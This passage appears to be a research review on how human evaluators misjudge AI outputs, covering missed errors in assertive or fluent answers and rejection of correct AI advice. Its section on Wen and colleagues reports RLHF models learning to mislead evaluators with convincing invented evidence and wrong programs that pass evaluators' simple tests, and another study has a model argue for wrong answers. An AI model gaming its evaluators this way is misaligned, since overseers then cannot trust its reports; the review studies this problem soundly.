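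The main evidence against an extra penalty comes from Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool made one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a $0.50 reward if it drew the right diagram. The rules gave them a reason to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

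More errors led to lower bids, which averaged $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The difficulty of the diagrams the tool got wrong mattered much less. Participants bid $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.161).

| Experiment | People | What the researchers measured | Extra penalty for easy or odd errors |
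|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfuss and Raux, maths | 425 who saw a failure | Estimated chance of success | About 5 percentage points |
| Dreyfuss and Raux, parenting | 905 | Choice of the chatbot link | 10 percentage points |
| Müller, railway images | 33 | Rating from 0 to 100 | 12.3 points |
| Anthis and colleagues, diagrams | 577 | Bid for a $0.50 reward | About 1 cent, not significant |

The conflict is smaller than it looks because the experiments used very different measures. In the maths experiment, an easy failure lowered the estimated chance of success by five points more than a hard one. The same difference in the diagram task should lower a bid for a $0.50 reward by about 2.5 cents more. Bids were also less sensitive to the tool's success rate than this calculation assumes. Between one error and five, the success rate fell by 40 points, which should have lowered bids by 20 cents, but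 they fell by about six.

At that rate, the penalty from the maths experiment would be worth less than one cent. Anthis and colleagues designed their experiment to detect a difference of about five cents, so it could easily have missed one this small. The calculation is rough because it applies a result from maths problems to diagrams.

Participants lowered their general expectations of AI slightly more after easy errors. The p-value was 0.036 in a one-sided test, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction, and would be about 0.07 in a two-sided test. Easy errors may therefore have changed what people thought of AI but not what they would pay for it.

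The tasks also differed in difficulty. In the maths experiment, more than three-quarters of people failed a typical hard problem. The hardest diagrams had only seven boxes and perhaps a fork, so people could probably draw them, though slowly. An AI's failure on the simple diagrams may therefore have looked less strange.

The tool's errors were also easy to learn from, because the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty and the errors were grouped at one end. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for complex ones, and their average bid might hide both changes. The parents who saw Dewey confuse car seats with baby food had no such pattern to learn. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a pattern of failure unlike a human's if they can see clearly what it is.

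People's expectations may also have changed since Dreyfuss and Raux ran their maths experiment in December 2023, because the public has since heard many stories about AI failing at simple things. In the diagram experiment, participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones, but the other participants didn't. This fits the idea that people stop projecting as they learn more about AI, but Anthis and colleagues found it in an exploratory analysis of many subgroups, so it needs a new test.

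### Where current models fail

Projection misleads an evaluator only if the tasks that are hard for AI differ from those that are hard for people. They do differ, which is why researchers often call AI capability "jagged". In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) write that leading models perform at expert level on many challenging tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) adds that small changes in wording or formatting can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A user who knows a model's average accuracy may therefore still have little idea whether to trust a particular answer.

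Some of the clearest recent failures are visual. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models in July on tasks such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, got 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%, despite its strong results in reasoning and coding. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may do better.

Results like these show that models fail at tasks people find easy, but they don't show that people would be surprised by the failures. An evaluator who has often seen chatbots miscount may well expect a model to have trouble with loops. To find out, researchers would have to ask people to predict a current model's results on the same tasks, as Dreyfuss and Raux did with ChatGPT 3.5.

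People's knowledge of a model's weaknesses can also go out of date quickly. When the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 appeared in 2025, leading AI systems scored under 5%, while people succeeded in 62% of recorded attempts, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). Scores have since risen greatly, so someone still relying on the early results would expect too many failures.

In some areas, people's sense of what is difficult is a good guide to where AI systems will fail. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models and people to predict the results of scientific experiments, and the models were less accurate on the experiments that people rated as harder to predict. The models' own difficulty ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy.

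How long a task takes people also helps predict whether an AI system will fail at it. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos completed half of the tasks that take a person up to about 16 hours. It estimates that, for models since GPT-4, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time is about a fifth of the length at which they succeed half the time, which would be around three hours for Mythos. It is therefore sensible for an evaluator to check long tasks more carefully than short ones, even though this projects human difficulty onto the model. Still, the paper concludes that it is hard to predict what models will fail at and why.

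Evaluators who work with several models face a further problem, because the models fail on different tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven models on programming tasks in unfamiliar code. The scores of the two best, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, correlated at only 0.42 across tasks, so one model's scores account for less than a fifth of the variation in the other's. On 14 tasks they differed by at least 40 percentage points, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra on six. How hard a task is for humans doesn't depend on the model, so it can't explain why one model succeeded where the other failed.

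## Why do evaluators miss errors in fluent answers?

To count the errors that evaluators miss, researchers need answers whose mistakes they already know. Several teams have collected such answers since 2023, and their evaluators accepted many that were wrong. However, most of these teams didn't ask what the evaluators believed about AI.

### Raters find fewer errors in assertive answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, examined what goes into a single quality score. They gathered 900 texts, most of them by language models of the time, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked the same texts for ten types of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. Because the groups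 were separate, the checklist couldn't influence the overall scores.

The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source text had much less effect. The raters weren't told to look anything up, so they may have missed the factual errors rather than noticed them and not minded.

The checklist verdicts also depended partly on general impressions. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that a model had written for a different request. People marked these answers as factually wrong more often, even though being irrelevant doesn't make an answer less true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression and then expect a bad answer to contain errors. If this also works in reverse, people whose first impression is good will expect few errors.

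In a second experiment, the researchers changed the models' tone with hidden instructions to be either cautious and uncertain, as if they didn't know the topic, or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers again marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

| Tone of the answers | Share that crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Share that the researchers marked as factually wrong |
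|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more assertive, the crowdworkers marked fewer errors, while the researchers found more. The crowdworkers marked more than half as many errors as the researchers found in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in assertive ones.

The researchers' percentages are rough because they seem to come from only about 50 to 60 answers for each tone, with errors in about six cautious answers and 14 assertive ones. The researchers also knew what they were testing, which could have made them look harder for errors in the assertive answers. But the fall in the crowdworkers' own figures doesn't depend on the researchers' judgment, and it is hard to explain by greater accuracy, since there is no sign that the assertive answers contained fewer mistakes.

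Lack of time probably contributed. Raters were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking two answers for several types of error. In that time, a rater can look up one or two claims at most, and may well choose the ones that sound doubtful.

The complexity of the wording mattered less than the tone. Hosking and colleagues also had models answer in very simple or very complex language, and crowdworkers marked factual errors in 5.1% of the simple answers and 4.4% of the complex ones.

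### Mistakes that anyone could catch

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted the errors, so they knew where the mistakes were. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 everyday questions, then edited them by hand. Some versions were correct, some contained false statements and some had spelling or grammar mistakes. Each kind came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50.

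The major factual errors were not subtle. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

The judges were 377 crowdworkers and 20 people with at least a master's degree, whom Wu and Aji call experts. They compared answers in pairs and chose the better one, or called a tie. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side will win. Among the experts, for example, short correct answers rated 137 points above longer answers with major errors. The predicted share of wins, counting a tie as half a win, is

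1 / (1 + 10^(−137/400)) ≈ 0.69.

The table applies the same formula to both groups.

| Comparison | Predicted wins for the correct answer, crowdworkers | Predicted wins for the correct answer, experts |
|---|---|---|
| Against an equally long answer with major errors | 59% | 83% |
| Short correct answer against a longer one with major errors | 42% | 69% |

In a study by Wu and Aji, crowdworkers slightly preferred longer answers full of false statements to short correct ones. A preference for detail may explain some of this, but the crowdworkers did no better when asked to judge accuracy separately. On accuracy, short correct answers rated only eight Elo points above short answers with major errors, a gap that predicts they would win about 51% of direct comparisons.

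The crowdworkers may have missed the error because they didn't read carefully. Lack of knowledge is an unlikely reason, since few adults believe that ten cups of coffee relieve stress. The crowdworkers could submit a verdict after 20 seconds, while the experts took about two minutes per pair. But the experts also had more education, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the extra time helped.

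### What happens when training rewards approval

If raters favour assertive answers, training on their ratings could make models more assertive, which would make errors harder for the next raters to find. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between an answer's assertiveness and its quality score. They also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. This is weak evidence about RLHF, because the models differed in many other ways.

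*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared the same model before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a short program to solve a competition-style coding problem.

The evaluators were 35 freelancers with experience in reading and question-answering, and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes to judge each reading answer and ten to judge each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

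Training requires far more verdicts than a few dozen people can give, so Wen and colleagues used automatic rewards that imitated human judgment. For the reading task, they tried one reward that imitated people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and another that imitated votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots and vote for the better one.

The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to build such a reward, so they first watched how people checked code. Evaluators ran an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. A test runs the program on an example input and compares the output with the right answer. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34.

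| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval after RLHF | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the answers were hardly more correct. A developer who judged progress by these evaluators' approval would have greatly overestimated how much the answers had improved.

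The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the increase. With the first reading reward, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two answers they were given.

The evaluators worked at least as hard when checking the trained version of the model. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for answers from both versions. For programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained version, 558 seconds compared with 540, and ran slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people.

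As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the model with a reward for correct answers instead of one for simulated human approval. Its answers became more accurate, and evaluators' rate of accepting wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the approval reward caused most of the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### How a useful check stops working

Wen and colleagues noticed that programming evaluators often looked first for code that would fail on unusual inputs. In one problem, each person in a queue has a 25-, 50- or 100-rouble note to buy a 25-rouble cinema ticket, and the program must work out whether the clerk can always give change. The untrained model's program checked the previous two customers' notes even when there were no previous customers. The evaluator recognised this common mistake and rejected the program.

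The trained model's program contained no such line. It was also wrong, but it passed all five tests the evaluator wrote, and the evaluator accepted it.

The trained model's wrong programs also had more complicated structures and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that make code easier to follow. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on tests. In another case, an evaluator accepted the trained model's program, which passed every test the evaluator had written but only 26.8% of the full set. The same evaluator rejected the untrained model's program, which passed 58.3% of the full set.

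These evaluators acted as if a wrong program would usually fail a simple test or contain a familiar mistake. This rule worked well for the untrained model, whose wrong programs typically failed the first test. After training, it was much less reliable, but the evaluators had no way of knowing this. One of Russell and colleagues' expert readers had a similar problem when a newer model started using contractions.

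This is the most direct link so far between beliefs about failure and missed errors, but it is partly an inference. Wen and colleagues recorded what the evaluators did and some of their reasons, but not their beliefs about AI. A programmer might run the same tests on a colleague's code. If so, the evaluators were relying on experience with human mistakes, as people do in human projection, but may not have had a theory about AI.

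The reason the check stopped working can be shown with a simple calculation. Suppose an evaluator receives 100 right programs and 100 wrong ones. She accepts all the right ones, along with any wrong ones that pass her check. The chance that an accepted program is right is then

100 / (100 + number of wrong programs that pass).

The first two rows of the table give Wen and colleagues' false acceptance rates for programs, rounded. The last row is invented to show what would happen if training continued in the same direction.

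| Stage | Wrong programs that pass, out of 100 | Chance that an accepted program is right |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 30 | 77% |
| After RLHF | 48 | 68% |
| After much more training of the same kind | 95 | 51% |

Before the evaluator checks anything, each program has a 50% chance of being right. In the last row, passing her check raises that chance to only 51%, although she is as careful as before. The reward removed only the mistakes she could see, so nearly all the remaining mistakes are ones she can't see.

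This can happen without intent to deceive. Jakesch and colleagues got a similar result without further training by selecting AI-written profiles that matched readers' beliefs about human writing.

In the reading task, the untrained model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to reject. In some, the model defended one answer for several sentences and then chose the other. In others, it cited irrelevant or nonsensical evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer with precise figures for the economic benefits of free access to research, and the evaluator named the statistics as a reason for agreeing. Evaluators were also more often completely certain that a wrong answer was right.

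### How far the result applies

Wen and colleagues used models with about seven billion weights, which was small even in 2024. For a larger model, giving the right answer may be an easier way to gain approval, in which case approval and correctness would rise together. A larger model may also produce more convincing arguments for wrong answers. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

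The three-minute limit was severe for the reading task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which is very roughly 3,700 words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would get through about a fifth of that in the time allowed, even without reading the model's argument. The evaluators therefore had to rely heavily on the argument. With unlimited time, they would probably have accepted fewer wrong answers, and the difference between the two versions of the model might have been smaller.

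A different criticism of the programming reward is that the researchers rewarded the model for passing two easy tests, so it unsurprisingly learned to pass easy tests. A developer who had all 34 tests would have little reason to use only two. Wen and colleagues reply that their reward imitated human judgment fairly well. Its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's, and higher than the 0.49 between human verdicts and true correctness. This supports their claim about what happens when training rewards hasty human approval, but not every developer trains on that alone.

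The reading results don't depend on those two tests, but they may have a different weakness. The paper's summary of the training data lists the question and answer options as the model's input, but not the passage. Some of the arguments quote passages, so it isn't clear what the model saw. If it had to answer without the passage, it had little chance to become more accurate and could earn a higher reward mainly by sounding convincing. Most developers would give a model the document it has to answer questions about.

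### Do people still miss errors from newer models?

In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues had three members of their own team evaluate four chatbots' answers to 23 questions over three rounds. The evaluators tended to treat long answers and long lists of references as signs of quality, even when the references were irrelevant or didn't exist. They also mixed up the criteria, so someone asked whether an answer was correct might instead judge how detailed it was.

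One question was about changes in a UNESCO charter on AI education, a document the researchers had invented. Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, replied that UNESCO had adopted the charter in May 2025. Google's Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, but then listed changes drawn from other documents. None of the three evaluators objected to Gemini's list, which was a lapse, though a milder one than believing the charter existed.

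The evaluators worked on communication technology and knew the purpose of the study, so general awareness that chatbots make mistakes didn't keep them from missing errors. They also reported an overwhelming workload, which may have made them rely more on length and references. The study had three evaluators and didn't count the errors they missed, so it is more useful for describing what people looked at than for measuring how often those features misled them.

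Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, asked 24 students who had studied digital logic to compare answers from GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and a Claude Haiku model to ten questions about electronic circuits. None of the models gave the official answer to any of the first seven questions, yet students called at least one of the answers correct in 68% of their judgments on those questions.

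The first question shows why the answers were convincing. The task was to give the order in which an unusually wired counter would run through its numbers. The correct order was 0, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4 and back to 0, but GPT and Claude treated the circuit as an ordinary counter that runs from 0 to 7. Their explanations would have been right for the circuit in most textbooks, so a student could catch the mistake only by tracing the wiring.

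The 68% figure is lower than random guessing would produce. For each question, students could answer that the first model was correct, the second, both or neither. Three of those four options would call a wrong answer correct, so someone choosing at random would do so 75% of the time. The students may have had very little idea which answers were right, rather than being strongly misled by the wrong ones.

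Some of the wrong answers were also partly right. On two questions, the models designed circuits that worked but ignored a restriction on how to build them. An AI system, Perplexity, decided which answers were correct. The students chose which models to compare and knew their names, so their opinion of a company could have influenced their verdicts, but the researchers didn't measure how much.

### When the assistant is always wrong

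None of these studies changed what evaluators believed while keeping the rest of the task the same. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) came closer, though its participants were asking for advice rather than evaluating a model. In the third of its four experiments, 420 students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and each then received advice on five of them. Some discussed each of these five with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer.

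For the first four questions, the assistant argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. On the last question, it always argued for the wrong answer. For that question, the researchers chose one that the participant had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. They also randomly chose which participants would learn the correct answer after each question.

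| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Persuaded of a wrong answer, with feedback | Persuaded of a wrong answer, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, participants trusted the two assistants about equally (the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance). Feedback made participants much less likely to believe an assistant that had always been wrong. It also made them more likely to believe one that had always been right, even though it was now wrong about something they had known. An evaluator who has seen a model do well may therefore be easier to mislead than one who knows nothing about it.

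Participants sometimes suspected that an assistant was unreliable without acting on it. In the second experiment, where nobody received feedback, participants rated how often each assistant said incorrect things on a seven-point scale. The assistant that had always been wrong averaged 4.0, and the one that had always been right averaged 3.0. Yet on the last question they persuaded 89% and 90% of participants, respectively.

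The argument itself also had a large effect. Other participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line message stating the assistant's answer, and 17% of them were persuaded to accept the wrong answer on the last question. Among those who had a conversation, and so could ask questions and hear reasons, 42% were persuaded.

A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, without telling participants which they were talking to. GPT-5 persuaded people in 83% of conversations and the humans in 65%. About half of those who talked to a human thought it was an AI, but they were about as likely to change their answer as those who thought it was a human. So general beliefs about how trustworthy AI is compared with people don't seem to have made much difference. This evidence is limited, because participants formed their own impressions of the adviser and reported them only at the end.

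These percentages show that people can't easily tell how reliable an assistant is from its explanations alone. They don't measure how often people accept ordinary mistakes, because models in normal use usually aren't told to argue for a wrong answer.

### Belief, time, knowledge and ease of reading

Time pressure probably explains why Wen and colleagues' evaluators made so many mistakes even before training. It can't by itself explain why they made more afterwards, because the time limit was the same and they spent at least as much time. None of these studies randomly assigned evaluators different time limits, so it is unclear how many errors a longer limit would have prevented.

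Knowledge seems to help, but it isn't enough. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, each extra ten points of confidence in the first answer lowered the odds of persuasion by about a quarter. But confidence only partly reflects knowledge, and many participants gave up correct answers they were confident in. Wu and Aji's crowdworkers missed an error about drinking ten cups of coffee a day, though they surely knew enough to catch it.

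Ease of reading could plausibly explain the missed errors in the reading task, where the trained model's arguments were more coherent. It doesn't explain the programming task, where training made the wrong programs harder to read and evaluators accepted more of them. The small difference between simple and complex answers in Hosking and colleagues' study also suggests that easy wording isn't the main problem. An assertive tone seems to matter more, but people may trust confident statements from anyone, so the effect needn't involve a belief about AI.

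The feedback experiment provides the strongest evidence that evaluators' beliefs affect whether they miss errors. Jones and colleagues randomly varied what participants could learn about an assistant's reliability, while keeping the time limit and type of question the same, and this changed how often participants accepted a wrong answer. The belief they studied was about how often the assistant was wrong. Evaluators also have beliefs about where mistakes will be and what they will look like, which this experiment didn't change. The best evidence on those beliefs is still the programming experiment, which didn't measure or change them directly.

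None of these studies separates all four causes, which may well work together. An evaluator with ten minutes can run only a few tests, so the errors she finds depend heavily on her idea of how programs fail. With an hour, she could also run tests she expected the program to pass, and a mistaken idea would cause her to miss fewer errors.

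## When do evaluators reject correct answers that look wrong?

An evaluator who expects AI mistakes to look a certain way may also reject correct answers that look that way. Researchers know less about these false rejections than about missed errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers on how well people use AI advice. Sixteen reported the accuracy of people's final decisions and 13 how often people followed wrong advice, but only eight reported how often people rejected correct advice. Some papers measured this less directly, by counting how often people who started out wrong switched to the AI's correct answer.

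Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish false acceptances from false rejections. An evaluator who wrongly accepts ten answers out of 100 and one who wrongly rejects ten are both 90% accurate. False rejections are also hard to notice outside experiments. Someone who acts on a wrong answer may discover the mistake, but people seldom go back to an answer they have rejected.

Evaluators can reject correct advice more often than they accept wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants rejected correct advice in 20.8% of trials and accepted wrong advice in about 15%. The AI was right three-quarters of the time, so there was more correct advice to reject. But participants were also only slightly better than chance at choosing which advice to override. Of the advice they overrode, 68% was correct, compared with the 75% expected if they had overridden it at random.

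Most of this evidence comes from people deciding whether to follow a verdict or a diagnosis, so applying it to raters who score a chatbot's answers is an inference.

### A lie detector that people overruled

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people each read and judged ten statements about events such as an operation, a car accident or a missed deadline. Half of the statements were deceptive. Participants saw an AI's verdict next to each statement, on a scale from −50 (very confident that it was a lie) to 50 (very confident that it was true), and then gave their own verdict on the same scale.

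The researchers invented the AI and its scores, which were right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other. They told each group the AI's accuracy. In the table, a positive shift means participants found a statement more truthful than the AI's score suggested. The last two columns give the chance that a true statement scores higher than a lie, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Accuracy of the AI | Average shift after "lie" | Average shift after "true" | AI alone | People using the AI |
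|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | +17.0 | −2.7 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 54% | +21.8 | −7.8 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

People with the accurate AI would have done much better by copying its verdicts. They disagreed most with its accusations, even though most of those were right. People with the inaccurate AI scored slightly higher by overruling it than they would have by copying it, but the difference could be due to chance.

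Participants also moved further from an accusation when the AI was more confident, which Loconte and colleagues interpret as an aversion to confident accusations. The scale itself may explain much of this, because a participant who gives every accusation the same weight would still move further from the confident ones. If she averages the AI's score with her own view, which leans towards "true" at 14 (the value that best fits the results), she answers an average accusation of about −25 with −5.5, a shift of 19.5. The shift is 29.5 for a confident accusation of −45 and only 9.5 for a hesitant one of −5.

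Averaging is still a mistake when the AI is accurate and the person isn't. Earlier research found that untrained people detect lies no better than chance, but the participants thought they were good at it. On a scale from 1 (the AI did better) to 10 (I did better), participants with the 89% accurate AI averaged 5.95, slightly in their own favour. The scores of people who rated themselves higher tended to differ more from the AI's.

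Loconte and colleagues also suggest that people assume honesty by default and hesitate to call someone a liar. A real judge might reasonably want strong evidence before making an accusation, but participants in this experiment only had to guess, and they had no information about consequences for the writer.

### Doctors who reject correct diagnoses

Doctors also reject correct advice, though they have better reasons than amateur lie detectors to trust their own judgment. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 ear specialists and trainees to classify 100 images of the ear as showing one of two diseases or neither. Three months later, the participants judged the same images again with the help of an AI's diagnosis, which was right for 95 of them.

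The table covers the cases where a doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. The last column is an upper limit, because the doctor and the AI could both be wrong.

| Doctors | Disagreements | Rejected the AI's diagnosis | Right after rejecting it | Right in all disagreements | Right if they had always accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 76 | 26 (34%) | 11 | 59 | Up to 63 |
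| Senior residents | 187 | 30 (16%) | 14 | 166 | Up to 168 |
| Junior residents | 236 | 48 (20%) | 8 | 187 | Up to 219 |

Professors rejected the AI's diagnosis most often, but they lost at most four correct diagnoses by doing so. Junior residents lost up to 32, because they were usually wrong when they overruled the AI.

Some of these rejections may not have been deliberate. The doctors typically spent three seconds on an image and might not have remembered their first diagnosis. In 33 other cases, they switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one even though the AI agreed with the right one. Yi and colleagues think this was ordinary inconsistency.

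Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, recorded the judgments of 22 doctors, with and without AI, as they checked videos of Barrett's oesophagus for early signs of cancer. When their unaided judgment was wrong and the AI was right, the doctors corrected 86 mistakes and kept 154. When interviewers asked why they had disregarded the AI, the doctors often had no specific reason and said it "did not feel right".

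Roser and colleagues suspect that the doctors ignored the advice because of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from a machine. But the experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so the doctors might have ignored a colleague just as often.

Information about an AI's reliability does not always help either. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment in which Agarwal and colleagues told radiologists that an AI's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning they matched how often the diagnoses were right. Many radiologists still replaced the AI's confident predictions with less accurate judgments of their own.

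### Three reasons for rejecting a right answer

A rater might mark a chatbot's correct answer wrong because she reached a different answer herself. The answer might also take an unfamiliar form, such as a proof that uses a method she has never seen, or resemble a known AI failure, such as a real reference whose title sounds invented. Only the last reason depends on a folk theory about AI. If she thought a colleague had written the answer, she should worry less about the reference, but the proof would be just as unfamiliar.

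The best-documented case is when a correct answer conflicts with the evaluator's own view. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed about 42,000 judgments on tasks that included medical images, faked videos and news headlines. When people disagreed with the AI, they rejected about two-thirds of its correct answers, adopting 34% of them compared with 20% of its wrong answers.

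People seem to have rejected many of those right answers simply because they had already chosen something else, not necessarily because the answers looked strange. When another person judged the same cases without seeing the AI's answer, they chose the right answer 71% of the time. Research summarised in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) also suggests that experienced radiologists are more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicts their first diagnosis.

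Evaluators can also reject an AI's answer even when it has changed their estimate. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that AI advice moved radiologists' probability estimates towards it, and that confident advice moved them further when it contradicted an extreme first opinion. A radiologist who raises the probability of pneumonia from 10% to 40% because of the AI's advice would still reject its diagnosis.

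There is less evidence on whether evaluators reject correct answers because their form is unfamiliar. The AI in the Barrett's experiment marked suspicious areas with a coloured overlay, which sometimes flickered. The overlay was steady in 82% of the cases where doctors corrected a mistake. Flickering may have made doctors trust the AI less, but it may also have been a fair sign that the AI was less reliable in those cases. Some doctors also said the videos didn't match how they usually examine patients.

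There is even less evidence that people reject right answers because they resemble AI failures. In the closest test, *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people answers from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Each person rated 18 answers: six right, six with subtle false details and six with obvious ones. They rated 72% of the right answers as accurate. The other 28% includes answers they were unsure about, so it isn't a false rejection rate.

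Half the participants saw a warning that the answers might be inaccurate. The warning made them more doubtful of false answers but not of correct ones, so reminding people that AI makes things up doesn't necessarily make them reject correct answers.

Nahar and colleagues made answers false by adding strange details, such as changing "white" to "a pale violet hue" or neon green, so someone who distrusted anything surprising would have done well. They didn't vary how surprising the true answers were. When explaining why they had judged answers to be hallucinations, 58% of participants cited a lack of common sense. A user in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) also recognised hallucinations because they "contradicted common sense". Many true facts also contradict common sense, but there appears to be no published test of how often people mistake them for hallucinations.

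In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), emergency clinicians who ignored an AI's recommendations said that it lacked nuance, could be wrong or gave no information about its training. These beliefs about AI are reasons to distrust any of its recommendations, so they don't explain why a clinician would reject a particular recommendation that was correct.

### AlphaGo's move 37

The best-known AI output that experts first doubted and later admired is a move in the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 went against conventional teaching. According to a quotation published by Google Arts & Culture, AlphaGo estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose it.

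Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost to AlphaGo and then helped its developers. At first he didn't know what to make of the move, but after about ten seconds he saw how it connected with the stones already on the board. AlphaGo won the game. Lee had thought AlphaGo was "merely a machine", but changed his mind when he saw the move, according to a statement published by Google DeepMind.

AlphaGo's move 37 shows that a good output can look wrong to experts and that seeing one can change what they believe about AI. But the move is famous because it was both odd and successful, so it can't show how often odd outputs are good. AlphaGo's mistake at move 79 of the fourth game helped Lee to his only win. In the fifth game, a commentator thought move 48 looked like a similar mistake, but Hassabis (2016) suggested in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that it could have been a creative new idea.

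The commentators also had no power to stop move 37. If AlphaGo had needed their approval, they might have chosen a conventional move instead, and nobody would have seen its effect on the game.

### When doubt is reasonable

Doubting odd-looking answers makes sense if they are more often wrong, but how much to doubt them depends on the model. Suppose that 5% of right answers and 30% of wrong answers look odd. The table shows the results for two invented models that each give 1,000 answers.

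| Right answers in total | Right answers that look odd | Wrong answers that look odd | Chance that an odd answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| 980 | 49 | 6 | 89% |

An evaluator who can't check the first model's answers has good reason to reject the odd ones. If she follows the same rule with the second model, she rejects 49 right answers to catch six wrong ones. That could still be worthwhile if a wrong answer would be very dangerous. Otherwise, her doubt is a bias, because she hasn't adjusted it to the better model.

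When an AI disagrees with a person, that is also a reason to doubt the AI somewhat. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, the AI was right in 77% of all cases but in only about 62% of those where it contradicted the person. People were therefore right to trust it less in these cases, but they trusted it too little. Their final answers were right about 52% of the time, so they would have done better by always following the AI.

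A more skilled evaluator should give her own view more weight when she disagrees with an AI. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, the AI was right in 67% of its disagreements with junior residents but only 55% of those with consultants.

Doctors have a stronger case for rejecting an AI's answer when several of them share the doubt. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested an AI on X-rays of children with brittle bones. At least five radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 cases, and they were right in 76.

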